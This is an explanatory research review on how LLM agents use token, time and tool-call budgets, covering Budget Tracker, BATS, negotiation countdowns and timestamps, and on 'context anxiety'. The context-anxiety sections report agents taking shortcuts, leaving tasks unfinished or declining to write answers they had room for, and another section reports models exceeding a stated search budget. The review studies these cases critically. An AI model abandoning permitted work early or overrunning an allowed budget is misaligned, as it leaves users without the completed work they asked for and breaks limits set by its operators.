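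The same agent can also make both errors, because a time forecast depends on both the expected amount of work and the expected speed. Fable generates about 80 tokens per second, so a reply of 20,000 tokens takes it a little over 4 minutes. If it expected to write only 12,000 tokens but assumed a speed of 15 tokens per second, it would forecast about 13 minutes. Its token estimate would be 40% too low, and its time forecast would be more than three times the actual time.

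Drawing on human durations, which is Garikaparthi's explanation, would produce an error like this. But the agents don't simply repeat human times. In another preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol predicted about three times. Both predicted that they would be faster than people, but they may still have underestimated by how much.

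To find out, researchers could ask an agent to estimate both tokens and minutes before each task, with no limit in the prompt, and divide the tokens by the minutes. If the resulting speed were far below the agent's real speed, the contrast would come mainly from a mistaken belief about speed, and telling the agent its real speed should remove much of the error. None of these studies asked for both estimates. Until one does, operators should correct token and time estimates separately, using their own records, because a rule that raises token estimates would make many time forecasts worse.

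## What changes when a counter is shown

An agent usually does better with a counter than without one, given the same task and limit. The gain is largest when the limit is tight enough to cut off work that could have succeeded. But the text that researchers add often includes more than a number, such as a reminder that there is a limit or advice on what to do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly separate the effects of the number, the reminder and the advice.

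### Budget Tracker

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a counter on agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agent has one tool that runs search queries and another that reads whole pages, with a separate limit on each. Let *b*<sub>*i*</sub> be the limit on tool *i*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) the number of calls the agent makes to it on question *x*. The aim is to find the strategy that maximises

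P(the answer to *x* is correct), subject to *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ≤ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every tool and every question

Under this objective, the agent gains nothing by leaving calls unused, so it should keep searching until it reaches the limit or has no chance of improving its answer. The stopping rule described earlier, by contrast, penalizes every step. Liu and colleagues measure cost separately, as the price of the tokens plus a tenth of a cent per tool call.

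Their counter, Budget Tracker, adds text in two places. After each tool result comes the status block described earlier, with separate counts for each tool. A guide at the start of the prompt also advises the agent how to search at each stage:

| Budget left | Searches | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Three to five varied queries at once | Up to two or three |
| 30% to 70% | Two or three precise queries | One or two |
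| 10% to 30% | One focused query | At most one |
| Under 10% | One last query, only if essential | One last page, only if essential |

The main test used three sets of questions: BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that need persistent browsing, a Chinese counterpart with 289, and 200 exam questions that require a search. The limit was 100 calls per tool. The scores below are percentages of correct answers without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs:

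| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

All nine scores rose, but only by 1 to 2.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the error margins. The margins overlap in six of the nine comparisons, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro scores on BrowseComp have a margin of 1.2 points either way. The tracker probably does have a modest effect, because if it made no difference, the chance of all nine scores rising would be about 1 in 500.

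Liu and colleagues also tried lower limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, and it cost 31.3% less. But this comparison changes both the limit and the tracker. When the limit was 10 in both cases, the agent cost 31% more with the tracker, and each correct answer cost about the same (53 cents with the tracker and 50 without). The tracker therefore led the agent to do more work within its limit, rather than the same work for less money. The agent read nearly twice as many pages but ran only 8% more searches.

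### Why agents leave their allowance unused

With a limit of 100 and no tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 searches and read one or two pages per question. It never reached the limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 30 searches and reached the limit on 2.6% of questions.

According to Liu and colleagues, the agent stopped when it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck, without knowing how much of its allowance was left. Its context window wasn't full either. They call this strategy rigid because the number of searches barely changed when the limit rose from 30 to 100. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%, which they describe as barely changing, although the tracker added no more than that at a limit of 100. The agent had run out of searches on about 9% of questions at the lower limit, and these may account for the rise.

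Seven in eight of the agent's answers were wrong. The same model got nearly twice as many right in a harness that made it search more, so the agent had often stopped too early.

One experiment also tested a simple reminder. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness sent a reminder that it still had tool budget and should look at other sources, until the agent had declined to use its tools five times in a row. With only the reminder, accuracy rose and then levelled off, but it kept rising when the agent also had the tracker. The reminder can therefore produce some of the improvement, but the tracker's figures or advice add to it.

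### BATS

BATS, short for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling, is a larger harness that Liu and colleagues built around the tracker. The agent first separates the clues that can lead to candidate answers from those that are only useful for checking them, and it keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a verification step compares the answer with each condition in the question. This step then accepts the answer, continues the attempt or abandons it for a new approach, depending on the result and the remaining budget. In the full version, the harness keeps starting new attempts until a budget runs out, and a final model call picks the best answer.

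The scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp show how much each part added:

| Harness | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 12.6% |
| With the tracker | 14.6% |
| With the tracker, planning and verification, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% |
| Full BATS, which continues until a budget runs out | 24.6% |

The tracker accounts for only 2 of the 12 points gained. Almost half of the gain comes from making new attempts until the budget runs out, which the harness enforces, so the agent doesn't have to decide to continue. Liu and colleagues didn't test BATS without the budget figures, so their results don't show whether planning and verification depend on those figures.

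For each question, full BATS runs 87 searches on average, reads 14 pages and costs about $1.10, eleven times as much as the plain agent. The extra spending doesn't explain all of the gain. When Liu and colleagues let the plain agent make repeated attempts and took its most common answer, BATS still scored higher for the same money. On the Chinese questions, the version of BATS that stops at the first verified answer reached about 37% for 23 cents per question, while the plain agent's repeated attempts cost more than 50 cents to reach that level.

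### Tight limits

The tracker made the biggest difference to coding agents. Liu and colleagues added it to a simple harness for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and limited the number of commands per task:

| Limit | Fixed without the tracker | Fixed with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 commands | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 commands | 53.2% | Not tested |
| 70 commands | 63.0% | 70.0% |

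With a limit of 50 commands, the tracker added almost 19 points, although the agent ran about 46 commands on average with or without it. This suggests that many runs reached the limit, probably before the agent had submitted a repair. Allowing ten more commands helped nearly as much as the tracker, which fits this explanation. An agent that can see how close the limit is can submit what it has before reaching it. In the web searches with a limit of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro never ran out of calls, so the tracker couldn't help in this way.

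On customer-service tasks with a limit of 10 tool calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%, and the agent made fewer calls. Without the tracker, the agent averaged 6.6 calls and succeeded 59.0% of the time whether the limit was 30 or 50. With the tracker, it succeeded 61.4% of the time at a limit of 30 and 63.2% at 50. Since those limits hardly affected the agent without the tracker, the gains at those limits can't come from avoiding a cutoff. They may be due to chance, or to something in the tracker's added text other than the number of calls left.

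The guide is one possible explanation for the effect. Liu and colleagues compared agents that received both the figures and the guide with agents that received neither, and didn't test either one alone. The counter that Zhang and colleagues gave their search agents had a similar problem, because it came with a warning that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Whether the effect comes from the advice or the counter matters to developers because fixed advice, unlike a counter, doesn't need updating during the run.

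### Negotiating against a deadline

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, came closer to isolating the effect of the number. They had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and one as the candidate. They had to agree on seven terms, such as salary, location and holiday. Each copy had a secret table showing how many points it would get for each option, and could instead take 4,500 points by walking away.

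The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. Each message took the time the model needed to generate it plus the time it would take to speak aloud at 150 words per minute. The prompt explained the speaking rule, but the agents had no clock. In the control condition, the prompt stated the total time once, at the start. The countdown condition added a line such as "137 seconds left" before each message from the other side.

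These are the deal rates for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations per figure:

| Time limit | Total stated once | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

The countdown made the agents more willing to accept an offer, but it didn't change the offers. In both conditions, they were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if both walked away. The share of offers accepted rose from 0.6% to 4.5% with the countdown. After adjusting for the time limit and the value of the offer, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher with the countdown.

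The countdown had little effect on pacing. In the ten model configurations that the researchers tested, it shortened messages by only about 3% to 8%, even though every word used up time and an agent short of time should have written much less. The standard version of GPT-5.1 still wrote about 200 words per message, or 80 seconds of speech, and made a deal in only 2.7% of negotiations.

When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, GPT-5.1-chat-latest made a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The two limits aren't equivalent, because a message limit lets the agents write as much as they like and doesn't require them to estimate time. But the result rules out a general inability to negotiate as the reason for the 4%.

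The researchers also removed the speaking time, so that only generation time counted. At 15 seconds, almost no negotiations succeeded, with or without the countdown. The countdown raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds and from 83% to 96% at 60 seconds. From 120 seconds upward, nearly all negotiations succeeded even without it. The countdown therefore mattered most when time was short but sufficient, much as Budget Tracker did on the coding tasks.

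### Countdown, reminder and self-estimate

A countdown repeats the fact that there is a deadline as well as giving the remaining time. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two further conditions to find out which of these matters, and whether agents could do the calculation themselves. They had also tried a plain instruction to hurry. The five conditions differ in what they give the agent:

| Condition | Remaining time | Repeated before each message | Advice |
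|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | Not given | No | None |
| Repeated total | Not given | Yes | None |
| Countdown | Given | Yes | None |
| Self-tracking | Agent estimates it | No, but the agent must do it each time | Choose a strategy that fits the estimate |
| Urgency cue | Not given | Yes | Act with urgency |

For self-tracking, the prompt told the agent to estimate the number of words so far, divide by 2.5 to get the elapsed seconds, subtract that from the total, and then decide on its strategy. The two new conditions ran in separate batches, each with its own control and countdown. The deal rates combine all three time limits, with 300 negotiations per figure:

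| Reminder batch | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Repeated total | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Countdown | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |

| Self-tracking batch | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Self-tracking | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

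Repeating the total time limit keeps the deadline in view without showing how much time is left. This produced about a quarter of the countdown's gain for GPT-4.1, a fifth for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and none for GPT-5-mini, so most of the countdown's benefit comes from something other than the reminder, probably the changing number. The control isn't perfect, since seeing "300 seconds" again just before time runs out could make an agent think it has plenty left.

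The self-tracking condition tests whether the agents already had enough information. GPT-5.1-chat-latest clearly did, because it made more deals when told to calculate the time itself than when shown the countdown. Its poor result in the control condition therefore doesn't show that it couldn't estimate the time, though it seems not to have used an estimate unless prompted. But the result doesn't prove that a self-estimate is better than a counter, because the self-tracking prompt also told the agent to base its strategy on the remaining time, and the countdown came without such advice. Sehgal and colleagues report the deal rates but not the accuracy of the estimates, and an agent that wrongly believed it was almost out of time might make more deals too.

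GPT-4.1 gained less from self-tracking than from the countdown. It has no hidden reasoning stage, and the prompt told it to keep the calculation out of its answer, so it had nowhere to write the calculation down. Its improvement over the control may have come from the instruction to think about time rather than from a good estimate.

For GPT-5-mini, the formula itself was probably a problem. It counts speaking time but ignores the time that models spend generating text. In the original control runs, where the limit averaged 300 seconds, the words in a typical negotiation took these models the following time to speak:

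- GPT-5.1-chat-latest: 251 seconds.
- GPT-4.1: 244 seconds.
- GPT-5-mini: 151 seconds.

The formula is therefore fairly close for the first two. GPT-5-mini writes about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per message, which probably took up much of its time, so even a perfect calculation could have shown two minutes left when there was almost no time left.

This can't be the full explanation, because self-tracking also hurt GPT-5-mini when the researchers removed the speaking time. It then made deals in 21%, 52% and 60% of negotiations at the three time limits, compared with 95% to 98% in the control condition. Estimating the length of the whole conversation before every message may have used up the time the agent was trying to track. A countdown avoids this because the harness does the calculation.

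Self-tracking was also unusually easy here because the prompt supplied both the formula and the rate for converting words into seconds. An agent that runs a test suite or waits for a web page has no such rate.

### When urgency works better than a number

In the urgency condition, each message began with "Deadline approaching" and an instruction to act with urgency. This cue contained no figures and appeared from the first reply onward, when the deadline was still minutes away. GPT-5.1-chat-latest still made more deals with the cue than with the countdown. The difference was statistically clear at 360 seconds and for the three time limits combined.

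This suggests that agents have trouble turning the time remaining into a decision. An agent told "137 seconds left" still has to work out whether to accept the current offer, while "act with urgency" is close to an instruction to accept it. The experiment also favours urgency, because any deal counts as a success, however early the agents make it and however they divide the points. An agent that accepted the first offer would score perfectly. Constant urgency could do harm on a task where rushing lowers quality, for example by encouraging context anxiety, in which agents wrap up early because they believe they are running out of context.

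The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten configurations in the original experiment. Qwen3-8B without reasoning made deals in 31.3% of negotiations in the control condition and 31.7% with the countdown, and Sehgal and colleagues found no clear explanation for such a small difference. Most of the other weak results are poor evidence about the effect of counters, because the models hardly ever reached a deal in either condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never made deals in more than 4% of negotiations. GPT-5 spent so long reasoning that it exchanged only two or three messages before time ran out.

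The results for GPT-5.1-chat-latest also changed over time. With the countdown, it made deals in 32% of negotiations in the original runs and 23% to 24% in the later batches. OpenAI can update the model behind that name, so Sehgal and colleagues compare conditions only within a batch. The newest models they tested date from November 2025. The three late-2026 agents in *AgentTime* differed greatly in how well they used a clock, so a countdown could affect current models quite differently.

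### A stated balance and one the agent must calculate

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single $10,000 budget for web searches across 500 questions and varied the price of a search. Before each question, the prompt listed the price, the budget, the number of questions answered so far and the number of searches made. One version of the prompt also included the number of searches remaining, which the other version left the agent to work out.

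If a search costs $100, for example, the budget covers 100 searches. After 40 searches, the first version states that 60 remain. In the second, the agent has to calculate

(10,000 − 100 × 40)/100 = 60

The models often exceeded the budget even when the prompt stated how many searches remained, so a counter that has reached zero evidently doesn't work as a hard limit by itself. When the models had to calculate the remaining number themselves, they failed to keep track of it. Telling them the price had uneven effects and sometimes made their choices worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the model should select the searches and enforce the budget.

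Even an agent that kept to its budget would have to decide which questions deserved a search. In a separate part of the study without a budget, Wu and colleagues compared what happened when models never searched, always searched, or chose for themselves. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the newest model they tested, on questions about people, products and other entities:

| Policy | Accuracy score | Share of questions searched |
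|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.85 | 0% |
| Always search | 0.86 | 100% |
| Model decides | 0.85 | 32% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.94 | 39% |

GPT-5.5 searched on nearly as many questions as the best policy but gained nothing on average, because it often searched on the wrong ones. A search can also make an answer worse. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, searching improved 44% of the answers that were weak without it but worsened 32% of those that were strong.

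The researchers trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether it needed help with a question, then gave the available searches to the questions with the highest predictions. With enough budget to search on 40% of the entity questions, this improved the scores of five of the six open-weight models by 0.02 to 0.05 and made no difference to the other. The method had an advantage because it ranked all the questions before using any searches, while the comparison kept the model's own searches in order until the budget ran out. An agent that receives its questions one at a time can't rank them in advance.

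### What timestamps fix

An agent may also need to know how much time has passed to judge whether earlier information is still good. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with conversations in which a user asks about something the agent has already looked up. For example, the agent should probably recheck a share price after three hours, but it shouldn't look up the radius of the Earth again.

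The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, generated 1,864 conversations from them, and gave each one a short, medium and long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again in each case. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people mostly agreed and scored 18 models as follows:

score = ½ (share of repeat-the-call cases in which the model called the tool + share of answer-directly cases in which it didn't)

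Random guessing, always calling the tool and never calling it all score 50%. Without timestamps, most models scored close to 50% and the best just above 55%, as expected, since nothing in the text showed how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often whether the information was stale or fresh, so the timestamps made them more cautious in general but not much better at telling the two apart.

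Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the elapsed time directly, for example by adding "2 minutes passed" to the timestamp, so that models didn't have to subtract. Most models did no better and the rest gained at most 4 points, which means subtraction wasn't the main obstacle.

Two other findings help explain this. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and used any word about time in at most 16%. The agents in *AgentTime* could work out how long a run had taken from clues in a transcript, but the researchers had asked them to, whereas the Qwen3 models would have had to think of time themselves. Models also called the tool more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length. They may have been using the number of messages to judge how much time had passed, much as some of Wang and colleagues' models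 relied on token counts when these conflicted with timestamps.

Cheng and colleagues tested reminders and advice separately from the timestamps. A general note that the environment might change and that the agent should be aware of the time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples of when to repeat a call helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. As in the negotiations, specific advice could help more than an accurate number, though here only for some models.

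Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to prefer the responses that people had chosen, giving more weight to the cases where people agreed most strongly. After training on 50 of the scenarios, all five models improved greatly on the other 26, so they can't simply have memorised which information goes out of date. They may have learned to pay attention to timestamps, or to judge better how quickly different kinds of information change. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the trained models again with the timestamps removed or deliberately wrong, as Siavoshian and colleagues did with *ChronoState*'s hidden clock.

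## Stopping too early as the context fills

In autumn 2025, developers began to report that some coding agents rush their work or leave it unfinished as their context fills, even when they have plenty of room. They call this context anxiety, a name for the behaviour that implies nothing about feelings. The engineers who reported it didn't publish how often it happens, and the main controlled study tested models on written puzzles rather than on agent tasks with tools. A low counter reading can lead an agent to stop early, but models without a falling counter also give up on answers that would have fitted, which suggests more than one cause.

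### Reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The name comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a blog post about adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to a new model. When the agent thought it was nearing the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also became more cautious with tool calls, after running many at once earlier in the session. This behaviour is reasonable when an agent is running out of room, but Cognition also saw it take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete when it had plenty left.

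The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, even though it gave very precise figures. Suppose an agent has used 110,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and each step adds 4,000. The remaining 90,000 tokens leave room for 22 more steps, but if the agent estimates that only 20,000 remain, it will plan for five.

A wrong figure is surprising, because Anthropic's context counter should have given Sonnet 4.5 the exact one. Cognition doesn't mention the counter. Perhaps the agent didn't receive it and produced a number in a format from its training data. Or it may have taken an outdated figure from a compaction summary.

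The agent also wrote more notes for itself near the end of its context window, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Preparing too early to run out of context can therefore use up the space the agent is trying to save. The notes also left out important details, and Devin did worse when Cognition relied on them instead of Cognition's own memory system.

Cognition found two remedies. The first was to repeat the reminder not to wrap up early at the end of the prompt, which helped when a reminder at the start wasn't enough. The second was to enable the one-million-token context window but have the harness cap use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it estimated that it had far more room than it would ever use.

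Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5 in its own harness for long coding runs. Compaction alone didn't solve it, so the engineers used context resets, which made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay. Each new agent also worked on only one feature at a time, which made it less likely to get near its context limit. The smaller jobs may therefore have helped as well as the fresh context.

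When Anthropic switched to Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Its engineering post reports that the new model "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

Better training is one possible reason for the change, but Opus 4.5 may also have had no falling number to react to. It isn't among the models that Anthropic lists as having context awareness. (The lists disagree about other models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, which the company's page on context windows has dropped.)

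These two companies worked closely with the model, and their accounts agree, so the behaviour was probably real. We don't know how common it was, because neither company reports how many runs ended early or how many of those could have succeeded with more work. Cognition reports that the new Devin is twice as fast and 12% better on Cognition's own tests, but these figures cover the whole rebuild, not just the remedies. Press coverage such as Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) repeated Cognition's account without new measurements.

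### The Tower of Hanoi study

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so the length of a correct answer is known in advance. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095. The model had to write every move on its own line in a single reply.

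Six models each attempted 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks. Technical errors left 1,585 of the 1,620 replies usable. A judge model then searched the reasoning behind each reply for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to anxiety if the model made such a statement and gave up, and to lack of capability otherwise.

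The table shows the share of failures that they put down to anxiety. It also compares each model's output cap with the tokens that a 12-disk answer needs, calculated from the paper's figures of about 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others:

| Model | Failures classed as anxiety | Output cap | Needed for 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
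| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 53,000 |

Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour gave the problem its name, has one of the lowest shares, so the puzzles and the reports about Devin may involve different behaviours. The statements also can't be a reaction to a falling number, because the puzzles involved no tools and even Anthropic's counter would not have updated.

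Some of the statements were true. Igbinedion and colleagues say every puzzle is well within the models' limits, but a 12-disk answer from a Claude model would be more than 1.5 times as long as its cap allows. A model that reports this is correct and isn't stopping too early.

This changes the result for Sonnet 4.5 much more than the result for Sonnet 3.7. By the published accuracy figures, Sonnet 4.5 failed about 75 puzzles, of which 29 had 12 disks. Only about 8 of its failures count as anxiety, and all 8 could be 12-disk puzzles. Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86, including all 30 with 12 disks. Even if every one of those 30 counted as anxiety, so would about 59% of its other failures. (These counts are approximate, because some of the published accuracies, such as 2%, aren't possible with 30 puzzles per size.)

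The judging is another weak point. The judge's instructions also count remarks that listing the moves would be impractical, and a model may find 1,023 lines pointless without believing that it lacks the room. Three people checked a sample of 50 replies, and compared with their consensus, the automatic method wrongly flagged 21% of the clean replies and missed 20% of those that should have been flagged. The three didn't agree well with each other either, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low shares for Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 are therefore hard to tell apart from zero, but errors of this size can't explain the high shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1.

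### Lower accuracy and longer answers

Igbinedion and colleagues compared replies from the same model to puzzles of the same size. Replies that included a statement about length were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct than replies without one. Among correct replies, those with such a statement were 2,323 tokens (54%) longer.

Part of the loss of accuracy comes from the test itself, because a model that declines to write out the moves is automatically marked wrong, whatever the reason. The extra length could also be a cause of the statements rather than an effect, since a model that reasons for longer has more chances to remark on how long the answer is. Wrong replies with such a statement also used more tokens than wrong replies without one, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that anxious models give up before making a genuine attempt.

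The paper also reports the experiment on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Accuracy was again lower when the model's reasoning contained a statement about length. But correct replies with such a statement were shorter than correct replies without one, the opposite of the Hanoi result, although the paper presents the two tasks as matching. The prompt asks for one short line per move and the largest grid needs only 24 moves, so a model that considers the answer too long to write out is badly mistaken, unless the judge misread its reasoning.

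### Whether overestimates cause the stopping

According to Igbinedion and colleagues, the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the task requires. As evidence, they compare the models' estimates with the actual token counts. The models overestimated by about 24% when their reasoning contained a statement about length and underestimated by 19% when it didn't.

However, the researchers asked for the estimate in a separate prompt, after the model had answered. They showed the model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it had taken, excluding the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts tokens in text it can already see. To explain why a model stopped, the researchers would need its estimate of the complete answer's length before it decided whether to write it.

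The same pattern could appear even if overestimating doesn't cause models to give up. A model that gives up usually leaves a short answer. If models tend to guess a middling length for any text, they will guess too high for short answers and too low for long ones. For example, a model that gives up after 500 tokens might guess 620, an overestimate of 24%, while one that writes a full answer of 5,000 tokens might guess 4,050, an underestimate of 19%.

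Differences between models could also contribute. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 made many of the statements about length, so if these two tend to overestimate token counts, the average estimate for replies with such statements will be high too. The analyses of accuracy and answer length account for differences between models but leave out the token estimates, so they don't show that a wrong estimate leads to giving up or to a wrong answer.

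A better test would be to ask each model beforehand how many tokens the full answer will take and how many it has, then give half the models the correct figures. With ten disks, DeepSeek R1 needs about 13,300 tokens and has 60,000 available. If overestimates cause the early stopping, the models given the correct figures should go on to write the moves.

Even a positive result might not apply to agents. An agent can save its work to a file and continue after compaction, while the models in this study had one reply and no tools. The length of a Hanoi answer can also be calculated with a formula, unlike the length of a software repair.

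### Training the behaviour away

The researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning that led to correct answers and contained no statements about length. The examples came from several stronger models and from the model itself. As a control, they trained another copy on correct reasoning without removing such statements. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles odd numbers. Correct answers, out of 30 at each size, were as follows:

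| Test | Before training | Filtered reasoning | All correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on filtered reasoning roughly halved the share of replies that contained statements about length, from 5% to 2% with three disks, from 28% to 12% with five and from 63% to 34% with seven. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that context anxiety is a changeable behaviour, not a limit on what the model can do.

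The drop is convincing evidence that training changes what the model writes, but weaker evidence that training changes how early the model stops. The judge checks only for explicit statements, and the training examples contained none. A model could learn to omit these statements and still stop early.

The accuracy gains were also small. On the Hanoi puzzles, the trained model solved three more out of 90. Filtering clearly made a difference with five disks, where the control lost 9 correct answers. But on the smallest grids the control gained 6 and the filtered version 8, so most of that improvement came from learning from correct reasoning in general.

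The seven-disk puzzles show why removing the behaviour may not help much by itself. A correct answer takes only about 1,650 tokens, so the model had plenty of room, yet before training, 63% of its replies contained a statement about length. After training, 34% did, but the model solved only one more puzzle. Most of these attempts would apparently have failed anyway. The trained model wrote as many as 38,000 tokens on puzzles it still got wrong. Stopping early may therefore have saved tokens, even though the model's original reason for stopping was false.

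### Four explanations and how to test them

At least four things could make an agent stop early as its context fills:

- It overreacts to a counter, treating a low but sufficient remaining amount as a reason to finish.
- Its self-estimate is wrong. It may underestimate the remaining amount or overestimate the remaining need.
- It has a habit from training. If long training runs often ended with a summary, for example, the model may have learned to write one whenever a conversation gets long.
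- Its performance declines generally in long contexts, so it loses track of unfinished work.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy in recalling information as the context grows, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users that performance gets worse as the window fills. An agent that has forgotten two of its ten instructions may stop after eight because it believes it has finished. This leaves the task incomplete, but it isn't context anxiety, because the agent has no belief about running out of context.

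Changing only the counter would help separate these explanations. The table shows whether each one, if it were the whole cause, predicts that the agent will still stop too early:

| Explanation | Counter hidden | Accurate counter shown | Counter shows more than is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction to a low counter | No | Yes | No |
| Remaining amount underestimated | Yes | No | No |
| Remaining need overestimated | Yes | Yes | No, if the figure is high enough |
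| Habit tied to conversation length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General decline in long contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could separate a habit of stopping early from a general decline by checking the agent's other mistakes. A decline should also make the agent forget instructions and repeat work, whereas an agent with the habit could stop early even though it remembers everything. The habit may also be tied to the counter, if the model learned in training that runs end when the number gets low. Changing the counter can't distinguish such a habit from an overreaction to the counter, because the habit would be causing the overreaction.

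Cognition's one-million-token setting in effect enlarged the agent's counter, or at least its belief about the size of its window. The agent worked with the same 200,000 tokens of text and behaved normally. If that account is accurate, neither a general decline nor a habit tied to length can be the main explanation for Devin's early stopping. Devin may have been overreacting to a true figure or underestimating what it had left, though the underestimates that Cognition saw favour the second explanation.

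It seems less likely that agents in general overestimate how many tokens they still need. In *BAGEN* and in Bai and colleagues' study, agents usually underestimated how many tokens they would need, which should make them take on too much work rather than stop too early. The Hanoi models might be an exception, but the estimates in that study came too late to show it.

It is unclear why a second reminder is needed at the end of the prompt. An instruction at the start may be more than 100,000 tokens away by the time the agent considers stopping, and its influence may have faded. Or the agent may remember the instruction perfectly well but give more weight to a recent low reading.

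Anthropic's experience with compaction doesn't settle the matter either. Compaction lowers the usage figure, so an agent that overreacts to the counter should recover afterwards. But the agent may stop working before compaction starts, or the summary may repeat its earlier statements about running out of context.

### Guidance for newer models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that, in very long sessions, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. The most common trigger is a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing such counts where possible and, if they must show them, to reassure the model that plenty of context remains.

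This supports the overreaction explanation, but Anthropic describes the cases as rare and does not report how often they occur with and without a countdown. Countdowns are also not the only trigger, though they are the most common.

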